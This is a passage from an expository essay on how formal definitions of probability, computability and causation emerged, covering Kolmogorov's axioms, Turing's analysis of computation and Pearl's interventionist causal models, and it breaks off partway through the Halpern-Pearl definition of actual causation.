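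Meanwhile, in 1919, the applied mathematician Richard von Mises had proposed a different kind of definition, based on what he called a *Kollektiv*, an infinite sequence of outcomes that meets two conditions. The frequency of each outcome must approach a limit, which is its probability. The limit must also stay the same in any subsequence that someone picks without knowing the outcomes in advance. The sequence heads, tails, heads, tails and so on satisfies the first condition but not the second, since a gambler who bets only on the odd-numbered tosses will always see heads.

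Von Mises wanted his two conditions to rule out successful gambling systems, but they did not quite do so. In the late 1930s Jean Ville showed that a gambler who varies the size of his bets as well as their timing can beat some sequences that satisfy both conditions.

### Kolmogorov's axioms

Andrei Kolmogorov was 29 when he began to write *Grundbegriffe der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* ("Foundations of the Theory of Probability") in November 1932, in a rented cottage on the Klyazma River. The book came out in 1933 and had 62 pages. He started from a set E of possible outcomes and a collection of subsets of E, which he called events. In modern wording his axioms are:

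1. If A and B are events, then so are "A or B", "A and B", and "A but not B".
2. E itself is an event.
3. Every event A has a probability P(A), which is a number no smaller than zero.
4. P(E) = 1.
5. If A and B have no outcome in common, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).
6. If A₁, A₂, A₃, … are events, each of which contains the next, and no outcome belongs to all of them, then P(Aₙ) approaches zero as n grows.

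The axioms don't require equally likely cases. Any six non-negative numbers that add up to 1 can be the probabilities of a loaded die's faces. Bertrand's chord problem is no longer a contradiction, because his three methods use three different probability measures P on the set of chords, and the problem has no answer until someone chooses one. The axioms don't determine which to choose.

Axiom 6 requires that if each event in an infinite sequence contains the next, and no outcome belongs to all of them, their probabilities tend to 0. Given the other five axioms, it is equivalent to countable additivity. It excludes the shares of whole numbers that refuted Broggi, because the sets of numbers greater than 1, greater than 2 and so on form such a sequence, yet each has a share of 1. So Kolmogorov's theory doesn't allow a lottery in which every whole number has the same chance. He adopted the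 axiom because it had proved expedient, without claiming that this was a fact about the world. Any process we can observe has finitely many distinguishable outcomes, he wrote, so infinite cases are only idealisations.

For conditional probability, Kolmogorov first gave the familiar formula

P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Another of Bertrand's puzzles shows how it works. One box has a gold medal in each of its two drawers, a second has a silver medal in each, and a third has one of each. You choose a box at random, open a drawer at random and see gold. The probability of seeing gold is 1/2 and the probability of choosing the mixed box and seeing gold is 1/6, so the probability that you chose the mixed box is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3, the same as before you opened the drawer. It may seem to be 1/2 because two boxes remain possible.

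The formula fails when P(A) is zero, because we cannot divide by zero. This is common with continuous quantities. For example, the probability that a random point on the Earth has a longitude of exactly 10 degrees is zero, yet we want to reason about the points that do. Kolmogorov solved this by defining the conditional probability for all possible results of a measurement at once. Let u be the result. The probability of B given u is a function g(u) whose average, over any range of results with positive probability, equals the ordinary conditional probability of B given that the result is in that range. Nikodym's theorem guarantees that such a function exists, and that any two such functions agree except on a set of results with probability zero.

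Kolmogorov used this to explain Bertrand's sphere. Suppose we learn that a random point on the sphere lies on a particular great circle through the poles. The probability that it is within 30 degrees of the equator depends on how we learned this. If we measured the point's longitude, the circle is one of a family that meet at the poles. Half the area of any thin bundle of such circles lies within 30 degrees of the equator, so the probability is 1/2. If we measured the point's distance from the plane of the circle, the circle is one of a family of parallel slices. All arcs of equal length are then equally likely, so the probability is 120/360, or 1/3. Kolmogorov concluded that conditioning on a single event of probability zero makes no sense without saying which family it belongs to.

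### Twenty years to the textbooks

Willy Feller praised Kolmogorov's book in a 1934 review, but most probabilists were slower to accept it. Mark Kac, then a student at Lwów in Poland, recalled looking at it and being put off by how abstract it was. At a colloquium in Geneva in 1937, participants still argued mainly about von Mises. Shafer and Vovk find that even the book's admirers did not mention its treatment of conditional probability, apparently because nobody yet knew what to do with it. The Swedish statistician Harald Cramér used Kolmogorov's axioms in a 1937 textbook but left out conditional probability. Several of the mathematicians in this history then died in the Second World War.

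The theory also had a gap. Kolmogorov had shown how to construct probabilities for quantities that vary randomly over time, but his construction covered too few events. For Brownian motion, the jittering of a tiny particle in a liquid, it left out the event that the particle moves along an unbroken path. The English translation of Kolmogorov's book appeared in 1950, and Joseph Doob gave the definitive treatment in *Stochastic Processes* (1953). A year later the French probabilist Paul Lévy, who had never used the axioms in his own research, acknowledged defeat.

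Kolmogorov explained in two pages how to connect his axioms with experience, but few people took up his explanation. Philosophers still dispute whether probabilities are frequencies, degrees of belief or something else.

### Dates

The long interval starts in 1654, which is also the date of the first working method. Pacioli had discussed the division of stakes 160 years earlier, but his rule did not work, and later mathematicians built on Pascal and Fermat. One could object that their letters are about fair shares, not probability. Starting from Huygens would make little difference, and starting from Bernoulli's definition would shorten the interval by 59 years.

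The formalism that was eventually accepted appeared in 1933, so the long interval, counted from 1654, is 279 years. The short interval, counted from Hilbert's lecture in 1900, is 33 years. It would be 44 years if counted from 1889, when Bertrand complained that choosing points at random on a sphere was not a precise enough idea, but his complaint was about only one question. The formalism was generally adopted around 1953.

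*The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Shafer and Vovk, 2006) quotes Fréchet's view that all the elements of Kolmogorov's axioms were available by 1909, when Borel brought countable additivity into probability. But Fréchet added that someone still had to put them together and "take responsibility for saying that nothing further is needed". Kolmogorov did that in 1933, and textbooks use his version.

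### Were they waiting for measure theory?

Bingham (2000), in *Studies in the history of probability and statistics XLVI. Measure into probability*, traces probability from Lebesgue in 1902 to Kolmogorov in 1933 and credits measure theory with a particular role in giving it its present form. Kolmogorov acknowledged this dependence in the preface to his 1933 book, where he wrote that the analogy between probability and measure was clear after Lebesgue, but that no one could base a theory on it until Fréchet had made measure independent of geometry. His definition of conditional probability also uses a theorem from 1930. Because the book relied on this recent mathematics, no one could have written it in the eighteenth century.

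Eighteenth-century mathematicians could have written the first five of Kolmogorov's axioms, which need no measure theory. The sixth adds nothing when the set of outcomes is finite. De Moivre had the addition rule in 1718, but he derived it from equally likely cases. The remaining step was to start from the rule itself, as the Russian statistician Evgeny Slutsky proposed in 1922. Slutsky assigned numbers to cases, equal or not, and required only that when a case splits into subcases, their numbers add up to the original one. He also suggested calling the numbers "valences" instead of "probabilities", so that probability would be just one interpretation of the calculus. All of this is simple arithmetic, but eighteenth-century mathematicians were not in the habit of treating a subject as a set of axioms open to several interpretations. Mathematicians only began to expect that of every subject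 around Hilbert's time.

Fréchet had the general theory of integration in 1915, but Kolmogorov's book, which used it to define probability, appeared 18 years later. The First World War caused part of the delay, since Fréchet spent about two and a half years at or near the front. In 1917 the American mathematician Theophil Hildebrandt complained that nobody had yet found an interesting example to apply the new theory to. Fréchet also thought that people made too much of axioms.

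"Waiting" is also an odd word for most of this period, because there was no public demand for an exact definition in the first 246 of the 279 years. Insurers, astronomers and physicists got on well enough with the classical rules. The complete definition needed measure theory, so it could not have come before the twentieth century. That explains much less of the 33 years after Hilbert's request in 1900, most of which passed after Lebesgue had published.

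Measure theory came late because Borel's covering argument depends on an exact definition of the real numbers and on the idea that some infinite sets can be arranged in a list, and mathematicians had neither before the 1870s. The history of probability therefore includes part of the history of calculus, so the two long intervals are not independent evidence about how long such work takes. Nobody could have shortened the wait by working directly on the missing tool, because Borel found it while studying where certain infinite series diverge, and a mathematician of 1850 who wanted to define probability would have had no reason to look there.

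## Computability, 1928 to 1936

A problem is computable if someone can solve it by following fixed rules. A clerk who has learned long multiplication can multiply any two whole numbers without understanding why the method works. Logicians call such a method effective. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), an effective method has finitely many exact instructions, ends after finitely many steps, and requires no insight or ingenuity from a person carrying it out with pencil and paper. This description is inexact because it doesn't explain what counts as insight. In 1936 several logicians published exact replacements for it.

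### From Leibniz to Hilbert

People used effective methods long before anyone studied them in general. Euclid's procedure for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers is more than two thousand years old. Leibniz wanted such a method for reasoning. In 1679 he wrote about a technique for finding unknown truths, and in 1685 he proposed representing truths by numbers, so that people who disagreed could calculate who was right. He hoped this would work in metaphysics and ethics as well as in mathematics. Two years before his death he was still writing that he might manage it if he were younger or had talented young men to help him.

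Leibniz had no language exact enough to calculate with. Gottlob Frege published one in 1879, a logic with symbols for "every" and "some" and explicit rules of inference. In 1903 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce found a routine for testing formulas that contain only words like "and", "or" and "not", and remarked that it would be easy to define a machine to perform it. He looked for a similar routine for "every" and "some" but did not find one.

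In his 1900 list of problems, Hilbert asked for axioms of probability and, in the tenth problem, for a process that determines, in a finite number of operations, whether an equation such as x² − 2y² = 1 has a solution in whole numbers. He did not say what counted as a process.

### The decision problem

In 1928 Hilbert and his assistant Wilhelm Ackermann published a logic textbook. They wrote that the main problem of mathematical logic was to find a single procedure that decides, for any formula of Frege's kind of logic, whether it is valid, meaning true whatever its symbols stand for. "If someone admires everyone, then everyone has an admirer" is valid. The reverse is not, because different people might have different admirers.

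Kurt Gödel showed soon afterwards that the valid formulas are exactly those that have a proof. A clerk can therefore confirm that a formula is valid by writing out all possible proofs, shortest first, until a proof of it turns up. But if the formula isn't valid, the clerk will go on forever without finding that out. A decision procedure would have to end in both cases.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* explains why many logicians wanted a decision procedure. A mathematician who can't find a proof doesn't know whether none exists or she has missed it, and the procedure would tell her. Heinrich Behmann, who probably coined the word *Entscheidungsproblem* ("decision problem"), said in 1921 that mathematicians could then leave proving theorems to labourers. Hilbert and Ackermann expected a procedure to exist, and logicians found procedures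 for several restricted classes of formulas. The Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy expected that there was none and was glad, because a procedure would leave mathematicians with nothing to do.

John von Neumann also suspected that no procedure existed, but in 1927 he wrote that there was no clue how to prove this. A logician who finds a procedure can show it to others, who will recognise that it is mechanical. But to prove that none exists, she has to make a claim about every possible procedure, including those nobody has thought of, so she needs to know exactly what a procedure is.

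### Church and Gödel

Alonzo Church, a logician at Princeton, published a new system of logic in 1932 as a foundation for mathematics. His students Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1935 that it was inconsistent. One part of it, the λ-calculus, was not affected, and the University of Helsinki's *Computability Course Lecture 1* describes it as a model of computation built on functions and their repetition. In this calculus, λx.E means the function that turns x into E, and we apply the function to something by substituting that thing for x in E. Church represented a number by the act of doing something that many times, so the number 2 is

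λf.λx.f(f(x))

The function that adds one is λn.λf.λx.f((n f) x). If we apply it to 2, then (2 f) x becomes f(f(x)), so the whole expression becomes λf.λx.f(f(f(x))), which is 3. A function of whole numbers is λ-definable if some expression produces all its values by substitutions like these.

Kleene found that one function after another was λ-definable, and Church concluded that all effectively calculable functions were. According to Soare's *Computability and Recursion*, Church proposed λ-definability to Gödel as a definition of effective calculability around March 1934, and Gödel rejected it as "thoroughly unsatisfactory".

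There was good reason to be careful, because logicians had already considered a natural class of functions that proved too small. A primitive recursive function is one whose value at x + 1 we can work out from its value at x. For example, 0 + y = y and (x + 1) + y = (x + y) + 1 together define addition. But in 1928 Ackermann described a function that anyone can calculate by rule and that is not primitive recursive. A later version of it has three equations:

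A(0, n) = n + 1
A(m + 1, 0) = A(m, 1)
A(m + 1, n + 1) = A(m, A(m + 1, n))

The Ackermann function grows too fast to be primitive recursive. A(1, 2) is 4, A(2, 2) is 7 and A(3, 2) is 29, but A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits.

In lectures at Princeton in 1934, Gödel defined a wider class, the general recursive functions, based on a suggestion that the French logician Jacques Herbrand had sent him in 1931. A function is general recursive if some finite list of equations lets us derive exactly one value for each argument by fixed rules of substitution. Ackermann's function is in this class. Gödel did not claim that the class contains every effectively calculable function, and later said he had not been at all convinced that it did.

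Church then restated his proposal in terms of Gödel's functions. According to Sieg's *Step by Recursive Step* (1997), Church had formulated the original version by February or March 1934 but did not announce it publicly until April 1935. In his 1936 paper, he argued that a calculation proceeds in steps, and that if each step is recursive, so is the whole calculation. But he assumed that each step must be recursive, which is nearly the claim he wanted to establish. The logician Emil Post complained that Church had presented a hypothesis as a definition, which hid the need to keep testing it.

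### Turing's clerk

In the spring of 1935 Alan Turing, a 22-year-old at Cambridge, heard the mathematician Max Newman lecture on the decision problem. Newman recalled suggesting that a constructive process is one that a machine can carry out. Turing wondered what sort of machine that would be, and found an answer by considering what the human clerks then called "computers" did.

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, made the following assumptions about a clerk who is calculating:

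- She writes symbols in the squares of a sheet of paper, and a long strip of squares would do as well.
- She uses finitely many symbols. If there were infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart.
- She can take in only a limited number of squares at once. Nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.
- When she looks elsewhere, the new squares are within a fixed distance of the old ones.
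- She has finitely many states of mind. If she needs to remember more, she can write it down.
- Her state of mind and the symbols in view determine what she does next and what her next state of mind will be.
- In one step she changes at most one symbol.

Turing pointed out that written notes can replace "states of mind", for anyone who distrusts that phrase. The clerk could stop after every step, forget everything and later resume from a note. Each note must contain the instructions for one step and for writing the next note.

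He then described a machine that does the clerk's work. It has a tape divided into squares, a scanner that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. A table specifies what it does for each combination of state and symbol. Here is a table for a machine that adds one to a number in binary notation, starting at the last digit:

- If the square contains 1, write 0 and move one square to the left.
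- If the square contains 0 or is blank, write 1 and stop.

A Turing machine that adds one to a binary number changes 1011 (eleven) to 1010, then to 1000 and finally to 1100 (twelve). A Turing machine can also copy a clerk who has a limited number of states of mind and sees a limited number of squares at once. It looks at the squares one after another and uses its internal states to keep track. So Turing machines can calculate anything that such a clerk can.

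Robin Gandy, Turing's only doctoral student, wrote in "The Confluence of Ideas in 1936" (1988) that this argument proves a theorem. The argument does not prove that everyone who calculates by rule has these limits. Turing admitted that arguments for such a claim must in the end appeal to intuition. Gandy thought Turing had dealt too briefly with the step from a sheet of paper to a strip.

### What no machine can do

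Because a machine's table is a finite text, Turing could turn it into a number and list all the machines. He also designed a universal machine, which reads the table of any other machine from its tape and does what that machine would do.

Some machines print digits forever, while others print a few and then get stuck. Suppose a machine D could tell which kind any given machine is. We could then build a machine H that goes through a list of all machines, uses D to skip the ones that get stuck, and prints the first digit of the first remaining machine, the second digit of the second, and so on. H never gets stuck, because every machine it takes a digit from prints forever. H is therefore one of the remaining machines, say the kth. But to print its kth digit, H must first find the kth digit that H prints, which returns it to the same step again and again. So H does get stuck, and this contradiction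 shows that D can't exist.

Turing then showed that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine will ever print a 0. For each machine M, he constructed a logical formula that has a proof exactly when M prints a 0. A decision procedure for logic would therefore determine which machines print a 0. If Turing machines can carry out every effective method, no such procedure exists.

Church had published the same conclusion a few months earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church* outlines his proof, which used the fact that no effective method can tell whether the substitutions in a λ-expression will ever end. Hilbert and Ackermann removed their optimistic sentence from the 1938 edition of their textbook.

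### What convinced Gödel

By the end of 1936 the proposed definitions had turned out to agree. Church and Kleene proved that the λ-definable functions are the same as the general recursive functions. Turing learned of Church's work while preparing his own for publication, and in August 1936 he added an outline proof that his machines compute the same functions. In October Post submitted a paper that independently gave nearly the same analysis as Turing's, describing a worker who moves along a row of boxes, marking them or erasing the marks. Logicians have since tried many other definitions, and all have given the same class of functions.

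This agreement is evidence because people who start from different ideas are unlikely to leave out exactly the same functions by accident. It isn't conclusive. The logician Georg Kreisel objected that all the definitions might share a systematic error, since proving them equivalent shows only that they are all right or all wrong. Soare points out that Gödel remained unconvinced when Church's paper appeared in 1936, although Gödel had defined one of the two classes whose agreement Church cited as evidence. In a 1968 letter, Gödel wrote that only Turing's paper had completely convinced him. Church had evidence that his class contained every function people had tried, but Turing explained why no calculation by rule could fall outside it. Church wrote in 1937 that Turing's definition had the advantage of being immediately evident.

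Once Gödel trusted the definition, he found the agreement remarkable for another reason, which he gave in 1946. The definition of computability does not depend on a choice of formalism. Other logical notions, such as provability, do, because for any consistent system that includes arithmetic there are statements that only a stronger system can prove. If we list all the computable functions, take the value of the nth function at n, and add one, we get a function that is not on the list. This function would be computable if we could compute the list, but we can't, because Turing's argument about D shows that no machine can separate the machines that always give an answer from those that get stuck. Gödel said that by "a kind of miracle" this method never produces a computable function that the definition leaves out.

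Gödel later complained that Turing had ignored the mind's constant development, which might allow the number of its distinguishable states to increase without limit. But he held that whether non-mechanical methods exist was a separate question from whether Turing had defined mechanical ones correctly.

### Dates

The accepted formalism dates from 1936. Mundici and Sieg's *Computability theory* (1998) describes Turing computability, or equivalently recursiveness, as the precise counterpart of effective calculability. Turing wrote in 1948 that logicians now agreed on this, and Kleene surveyed the evidence in a 1952 textbook, so general adoption came around 1950.

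The short interval is eight years if it starts with Hilbert and Ackermann's 1928 textbook. This is the usual starting point because the textbook made famous the problem that Church and Turing were answering, and Turing referred his readers to the book. But Hilbert and Ackermann asked for a procedure without asking for a definition of one. In a 1917 lecture in Zurich, Hilbert had already called for research on the concept of "decidability by a finite number of operations". That fits the marker at least as well, and it makes the short interval 19 years.

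The long interval runs 257 years, from Leibniz in 1679 to 1936. Hilbert and Ackermann credited Leibniz on their first page with the first clear idea of a mathematical logic, so people working on the decision problem recognised him as a predecessor. One can object that he wanted to build a method and did not ask what methods in general can do. Starting from Frege would give 57 years, although he made the concept of proof exact, not the concept of procedure. Starting from Peirce's search for a routine would give 33. The first working methods, such as Euclid's, came about two thousand years before Leibniz.

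### Why it took so little time after 1928

One possible explanation, that a few people worked on the problem in close contact, has mixed support. At Princeton, Church worked with his students and with Gödel, whose objections made him change his proposal. But the definition Gödel accepted was Turing's, which Turing had found at Cambridge before he knew of Church's. Post worked alone and was earlier than any of them. In the early 1920s he devised a system that he later said corresponded to Turing's universal machine, and he argued that the decision problem for systems of his kind was unsolvable. His account of this work was not published until 1965. Contact seems to have mattered mainly for spreading the question. Newman heard Hilbert speak about the decision problem at a congress in Bologna in 1928, and Turing heard about it from Newman seven years later.

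Another explanation is that logicians had already built the formal logic needed to state the decision problem and prove it unsolvable. Martin Davis observed in 1965 that Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem was already enough to show that the problem is unsolvable, though nobody noticed at the time. But the definition of a Turing machine requires hardly any logic. Gandy noted that the operations Charles Babbage planned for his Analytical Engine, a programmable calculating machine he conceived around 1834, are enough to compute every function that a Turing machine can. Mathematicians of Babbage's time could have understood Turing's definition, but they had no theorem to prove with it.

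The evidence best supports the explanation that the question was sharp, but a sharp question was not always enough. Hilbert's tenth problem was just as sharp, and for decades it did not lead anyone to define a procedure. Hilbert expected a positive answer, and people can look for a procedure without a definition, but they need one to prove that no procedure exists. The tenth problem remained open until 1970, when the Russian mathematician Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that the procedure Hilbert had asked for does not exist, a result that no one could have stated exactly before 1936. Similarly, Gödel needed a definition because he wanted to extend his incompleteness theorem to every formal system, and so had to say what a formal system was. It is much less clear whether there is a comparable question about agency.

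## Causation, 1739 to the present

Mathematicians largely stopped looking for a definition of probability after Kolmogorov's, and logicians stopped looking for one of computation after Turing's. The search for a definition of causation continues. Scientists can now define an intervention in a system precisely, and they can often work out its effect without carrying it out. But they use two different frameworks to do so, and they have no agreed definition of the cause of a single event, such as a particular fire.

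### Regular succession

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume defined a cause as an object that comes before another and next to it, provided that all objects like the first stand in the same relation to objects like the second. On this definition, striking a match causes a flame because flames regularly follow when similar matches are struck. Hume found no further tie between the two events. He thought that people who have often seen one thing follow another come to expect it, and that they mistake this habit of mind for a necessity in the things themselves.

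The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) describes several cases that Hume's definition gets wrong. In one, two effects share a common cause. A fall in air pressure always makes a barometer drop and then brings a storm. The drop regularly comes before the storm, so by Hume's definition it causes the storm, although smashing the barometer would not prevent the storm. The definition also misses causes that act only once. A giant meteor may have killed the dinosaurs, but later meteors could not do the same because the dinosaurs were already extinct.

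In 1843 John Stuart Mill revised the regularity account in two ways. He defined the cause as all the conditions that together are enough for the effect, including the absence of anything that would prevent it. He also required the regularity to be a law of nature. This second requirement means that a cock's crow before every sunrise doesn't count as the cause of the sunrise, since no law connects the two. It helps less with the barometer, because the laws of physics explain why the needle drops whenever the pressure does.

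In his 1912 address *On the Notion of Cause, with Applications to the Free-Will Problem*, Russell proposed dropping the word "cause" from philosophy. He had looked it up in a philosophical dictionary and found three definitions that contradicted one another. His main argument was that no two instants are next to each other, so some time must pass between a cause and its effect, and something can prevent the effect in the meantime. If someone puts a penny in a ticket machine, for example, an earthquake could wreck the machine before the ticket comes out. To be sure of the ticket, we would have to count the surroundings as part of the cause. But the more of the surroundings we include, the less likely the same cause is to recur, and a law about causes that never recur is useless.

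Russell called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age". He thought that advanced sciences had already stopped using the concept of cause, since astronomers never use the word when they calculate the effects of gravitation. According to PhilPapers' *Causal eliminativism*, he later became more accepting of causal terms in science, though some philosophers still hold that there are no causes at the level of fundamental physics. If everyone had followed his earlier advice and dropped the concept, it would never have been defined. But farmers and doctors still needed it. A doctor has to know what will happen if she gives a drug, whereas an astronomer only has to predict where Mars will be.

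### Causes in statistics

The American geneticist Sewall Wright published a method for such questions in 1921. He drew arrows from causes to effects and gave each arrow a number for the strength of the direct influence. Multiplying the numbers along each route between two things and adding the products gives their correlation. In an example with invented numbers, a larger litter makes newborn guinea pigs lighter (−0.5) and shortens the pregnancy (−0.5), while a longer pregnancy makes them heavier (0.3). The correlation between litter size and birth weight should then be −0.5 + (−0.5 × 0.3) = −0.65. Breeders can measure the correlations and work backwards to the strength of each arrow.

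But they have to draw the arrows first. Wright wrote that his method combined correlations with what people already knew about the causes. When the causes were uncertain, it could only show what followed from a particular hypothesis.

Progress was slow after that. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the writer Dana Mackenzie blamed Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, claiming that their invention of correlation had driven causes out of statistics. *Wright's path analysis*, an article on the history of the method, disputes that Pearson's followers were mainly responsible and notes that Wright could not have devised his method without correlation coefficients.

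The Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman, writing about field trials in 1923, imagined that each plot has several potential yields, one for each crop variety a farmer might plant there. The effect of changing the variety is the difference between two of these yields. The farmer sees only one of them, so he can't observe the effect on any single plot. But if he assigns varieties to plots at random, the difference between the group averages is a fair estimate of the average effect. In 1974 the American statistician Donald Rubin extended the idea to studies without randomisation.

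Philosophers were meanwhile trying to define causes in terms of probability. *The Direction of Time*, by the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach, appeared in 1956, three years after his death. He held that if two events occur together more often than chance would explain, and neither causes the other, then they have a common cause that accounts for the link. Suppose the air pressure is low on half of all days. On those days the barometer drops with probability 0.9 and a storm comes with probability 0.6, independently of each other. On other days each has probability 0.1, again independently. Storms then come on 35% of all days but on 55% of days when the barometer drops. Among low-pressure days, though, storms come on 60% whether or not the barometer drops, so the barometer adds no information once we know the pressure.

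Reichenbach's condition can't identify a common cause by itself. Low pressure causes both the drop in the barometer and the storm, but the probabilities could be the same if the drop caused the low pressure and the low pressure caused the storm.

In 1973 the American philosopher David Lewis proposed, roughly, that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first, or if a chain of such dependences connects them. To decide what would have happened, we consider the possible worlds most similar to ours in which the first event does not occur. A falling barometer does not cause a storm, for example, because the storm would still have come if the barometer had been stuck. Lewis's theory largely displaced the regularity theories, but it depends on judgements about which worlds are most similar, which are hard to make exact.

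### Interventions

In 1993 the philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines published a general theory of causal diagrams, including methods for inferring parts of a diagram from data and a theorem about the results of manipulating a variable. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, made intervention the central concept. He started with farmers who fumigate soil to protect their oats from eelworms. The farmers insist on choosing the plots themselves, and their choice depends on how many worms there were last year, which nobody measured. So the treated plots differ from the untreated ones in more than the treatment. Pearl showed that the total effect of fumigation on the oats can still be calculated, given his diagram of the causes and three counts of the worms during the current season.

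In Pearl's models, an equation determines each variable from its direct causes and a random disturbance. Each equation represents a separate mechanism, which keeps working when someone interferes with the others. An intervention is then easy to define:

*To set X to the value x, delete the equation that determines X, put x in its place, and leave every other equation alone. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y in the altered model.*

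Pearl used the notation set(x) in 1995 and do(x) in later work. The econometricians Robert Strotz and Herman Wold had already proposed in 1960 representing an intervention by wiping out an equation.

In the model, pushing the barometer's needle down by hand deletes the equation that connects it to the air pressure. The probability of a storm is 0.55 if we see the needle drop, but 0.35 if we push it down, the same as on any other day. If the barometer controlled the pressure, pushing the needle down would make a storm more likely. The common-cause model and the chain model can therefore have the same observed probabilities but give different answers when we intervene.

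Often nobody can intervene, and the answer has to come from observation. Suppose that Z affects both the treatment X and the outcome Y, and that X affects Y. The probability of any combination of values is

P(z) × P(x | z) × P(y | x, z)

An intervention on X removes the middle factor, because X no longer depends on Z. Adding up the rest over all values of Z gives the adjustment formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z)

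The ordinary conditional probability P(y | x) is the same sum with P(z | x) in place of P(z). When we observe who received the treatment, we weight each kind of case by its share of the people who were treated, but to find out what the treatment would do, we have to weight it by its share of the whole population.

Pearl also proved a test, the back-door criterion, for deciding which variables Z may contain. None of them may be an effect of X, and together they must block every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow pointing into X. Adjusting for a variable normally blocks the paths that pass through it, but if two arrows on a path meet at that variable, adjusting for it opens the path. If a school admits only pupils who are good at maths or at sport, every pupil there who is bad at sport is good at maths, so the two talents look connected although neither affects the other. Adjusting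 for everything one has measured is therefore a mistake.

### Kidney stones

Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi*, compared ways of removing kidney stones. Open surgery, which we can call treatment A, succeeded in 273 of 350 patients. Treatment B, in which the surgeon removes the stone through a small puncture, succeeded in 289 of 350. Julious and Mullee (1994), in *Confounding and Simpson's paradox*, returned to the figures and divided the patients by the size of their stones:

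| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

A did better with small stones and better with large ones, yet worse overall. The reason is that large stones are harder to treat, and most of the patients who had open surgery had large stones. To apply the adjustment formula, let Z be the size of the stone. Of the 700 patients, 357 had small stones and 343 had large ones, which gives weights of 0.51 and 0.49:

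P(success | do(A)) = 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 ≈ 0.83

P(success | do(B)) = 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 ≈ 0.78

By coincidence, the adjusted rates are almost exactly the unadjusted rates swapped. *Causal Confirmation Measures* (2023) also finds that A does better when the same figures are weighted this way.

The calculation is correct only if the diagram is. Surgeons may also have considered a patient's age or general health, and we would then have to adjust for those too. A different diagram can even reverse the conclusion about which treatment is better. Suppose the rows of the table separated patients by whether they had an infection after the operation, instead of by stone size. The treatment could then affect the outcome by causing or preventing infections, and adjusting for infection would hide part of its effect. If nothing else influenced the choice of treatment, the bottom row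 would give the right comparison, and B would be the better treatment. We cannot work out which of these situations we are in from the numbers in the table alone.

### Two frameworks

Neyman and Rubin's potential outcomes remain in use alongside Pearl's diagrams. In *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019), the economist Guido Imbens compared the two and called them complementary. He had worked with Rubin and mostly used potential outcomes himself. He thought that diagrams made some questions easier, especially with many variables, and that they deserved more influence in economics than they had. But economists often rely on assumptions that are easier to state with potential outcomes, such as that a treatment never pushes anyone in the wrong direction. They also tend to work with few variables, in a handful of standard situations where the methods are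 well understood.

Much of the difference is in language. Pearl showed in 1995 that his equations determine the potential outcomes, since the outcome for a given x is whatever the equations produce when X is set to x. He also showed that the back-door criterion matches a condition that Rubin and Paul Rosenbaum had stated in 1983. Logicians soon treated Turing, Church and Gödel's definitions as one subject after they proved equivalent, but statisticians did not do the same with these two approaches. According to Pearl, Rubin dismissed the diagrams in 2009 as "non-scientific ad-hockery". *Mostly Harmless Econometrics*, a well-known 2008 textbook, has no such diagrams.

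The two camps also differ in how readily they answer questions about what would have happened to a particular person. Suppose that in a large randomised trial, half of the patients given a drug recover, and so do half of those not given it. The drug may do nothing for anyone, or it may cure half of the patients and stop the other half from recovering. Both explanations fit the data, so if a patient took the drug and recovered, we can't tell from the trial whether she would have recovered anyway. In Pearl's framework the question has an exact answer once someone writes down the equations. Imbens reports that people who use potential outcomes are more wary of giving definite answers of this kind.

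Imbens's most serious objection is that researchers learn too little about the world from the diagrams. He summarised the method's promise as "if you tell me how the world works" in the form of a full diagram, I can tell you the answers. Whether that is satisfactory depends on how much a researcher is willing to assume. Imbens found no substantial empirical examples in Pearl's books, which used what Pearl called toy models. He wrote that economists had quickly adopted other new methods that came with such examples.

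Pearl had already replied in the 1995 paper, where he wrote that his purpose was to test whether a researcher's assumptions were sufficient for the conclusion, not to confirm or reject them. He later answered Imbens point by point on his blog, *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice*, where he described the derivation of potential outcomes from equations as one of the fundamental laws of his framework. He seems right about the logic. The kidney-stone table shows that data alone can't settle what a treatment does, so every method needs causal assumptions, and a diagram at least makes them visible. But this doesn't answer Imbens's complaint about practice, because a theorem that assumes the diagram's arrows are correct is little help to an economist who doubts them.

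Hume tried to explain causes in terms of things that are not causes, namely succession and nearness. Pearl did not, because his equations already describe which mechanisms produce which variables. They therefore don't explain what it is for one thing to produce another. Kolmogorov's axioms similarly leave open what a probability is.

### Who broke the bottle?

Doctors ask what a treatment does in general, while courts ask what caused one particular death, which philosophers call a question of actual causation. Lawyers use the "but-for" test, under which an act counts as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. The test fails in a case that Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, takes from the philosophical literature. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first and shatters it. Billy's throw is accurate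 too, so the bottle would have broken without Suzy's, and the test wrongly implies that her throw was not a cause.

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and Pearl published a definition for such cases in 2001. They revised it in 2005 after a counterexample, and Halpern simplified it in 2015 after several more. In the 2015 version, X = x is an actual cause of an event if three conditions hold:

1. X = x and the event both happened.
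2. There is another value of X, and a set of other variables, such that the event would not have happened if X had taken that value while those variables stayed exactly as they actually were.
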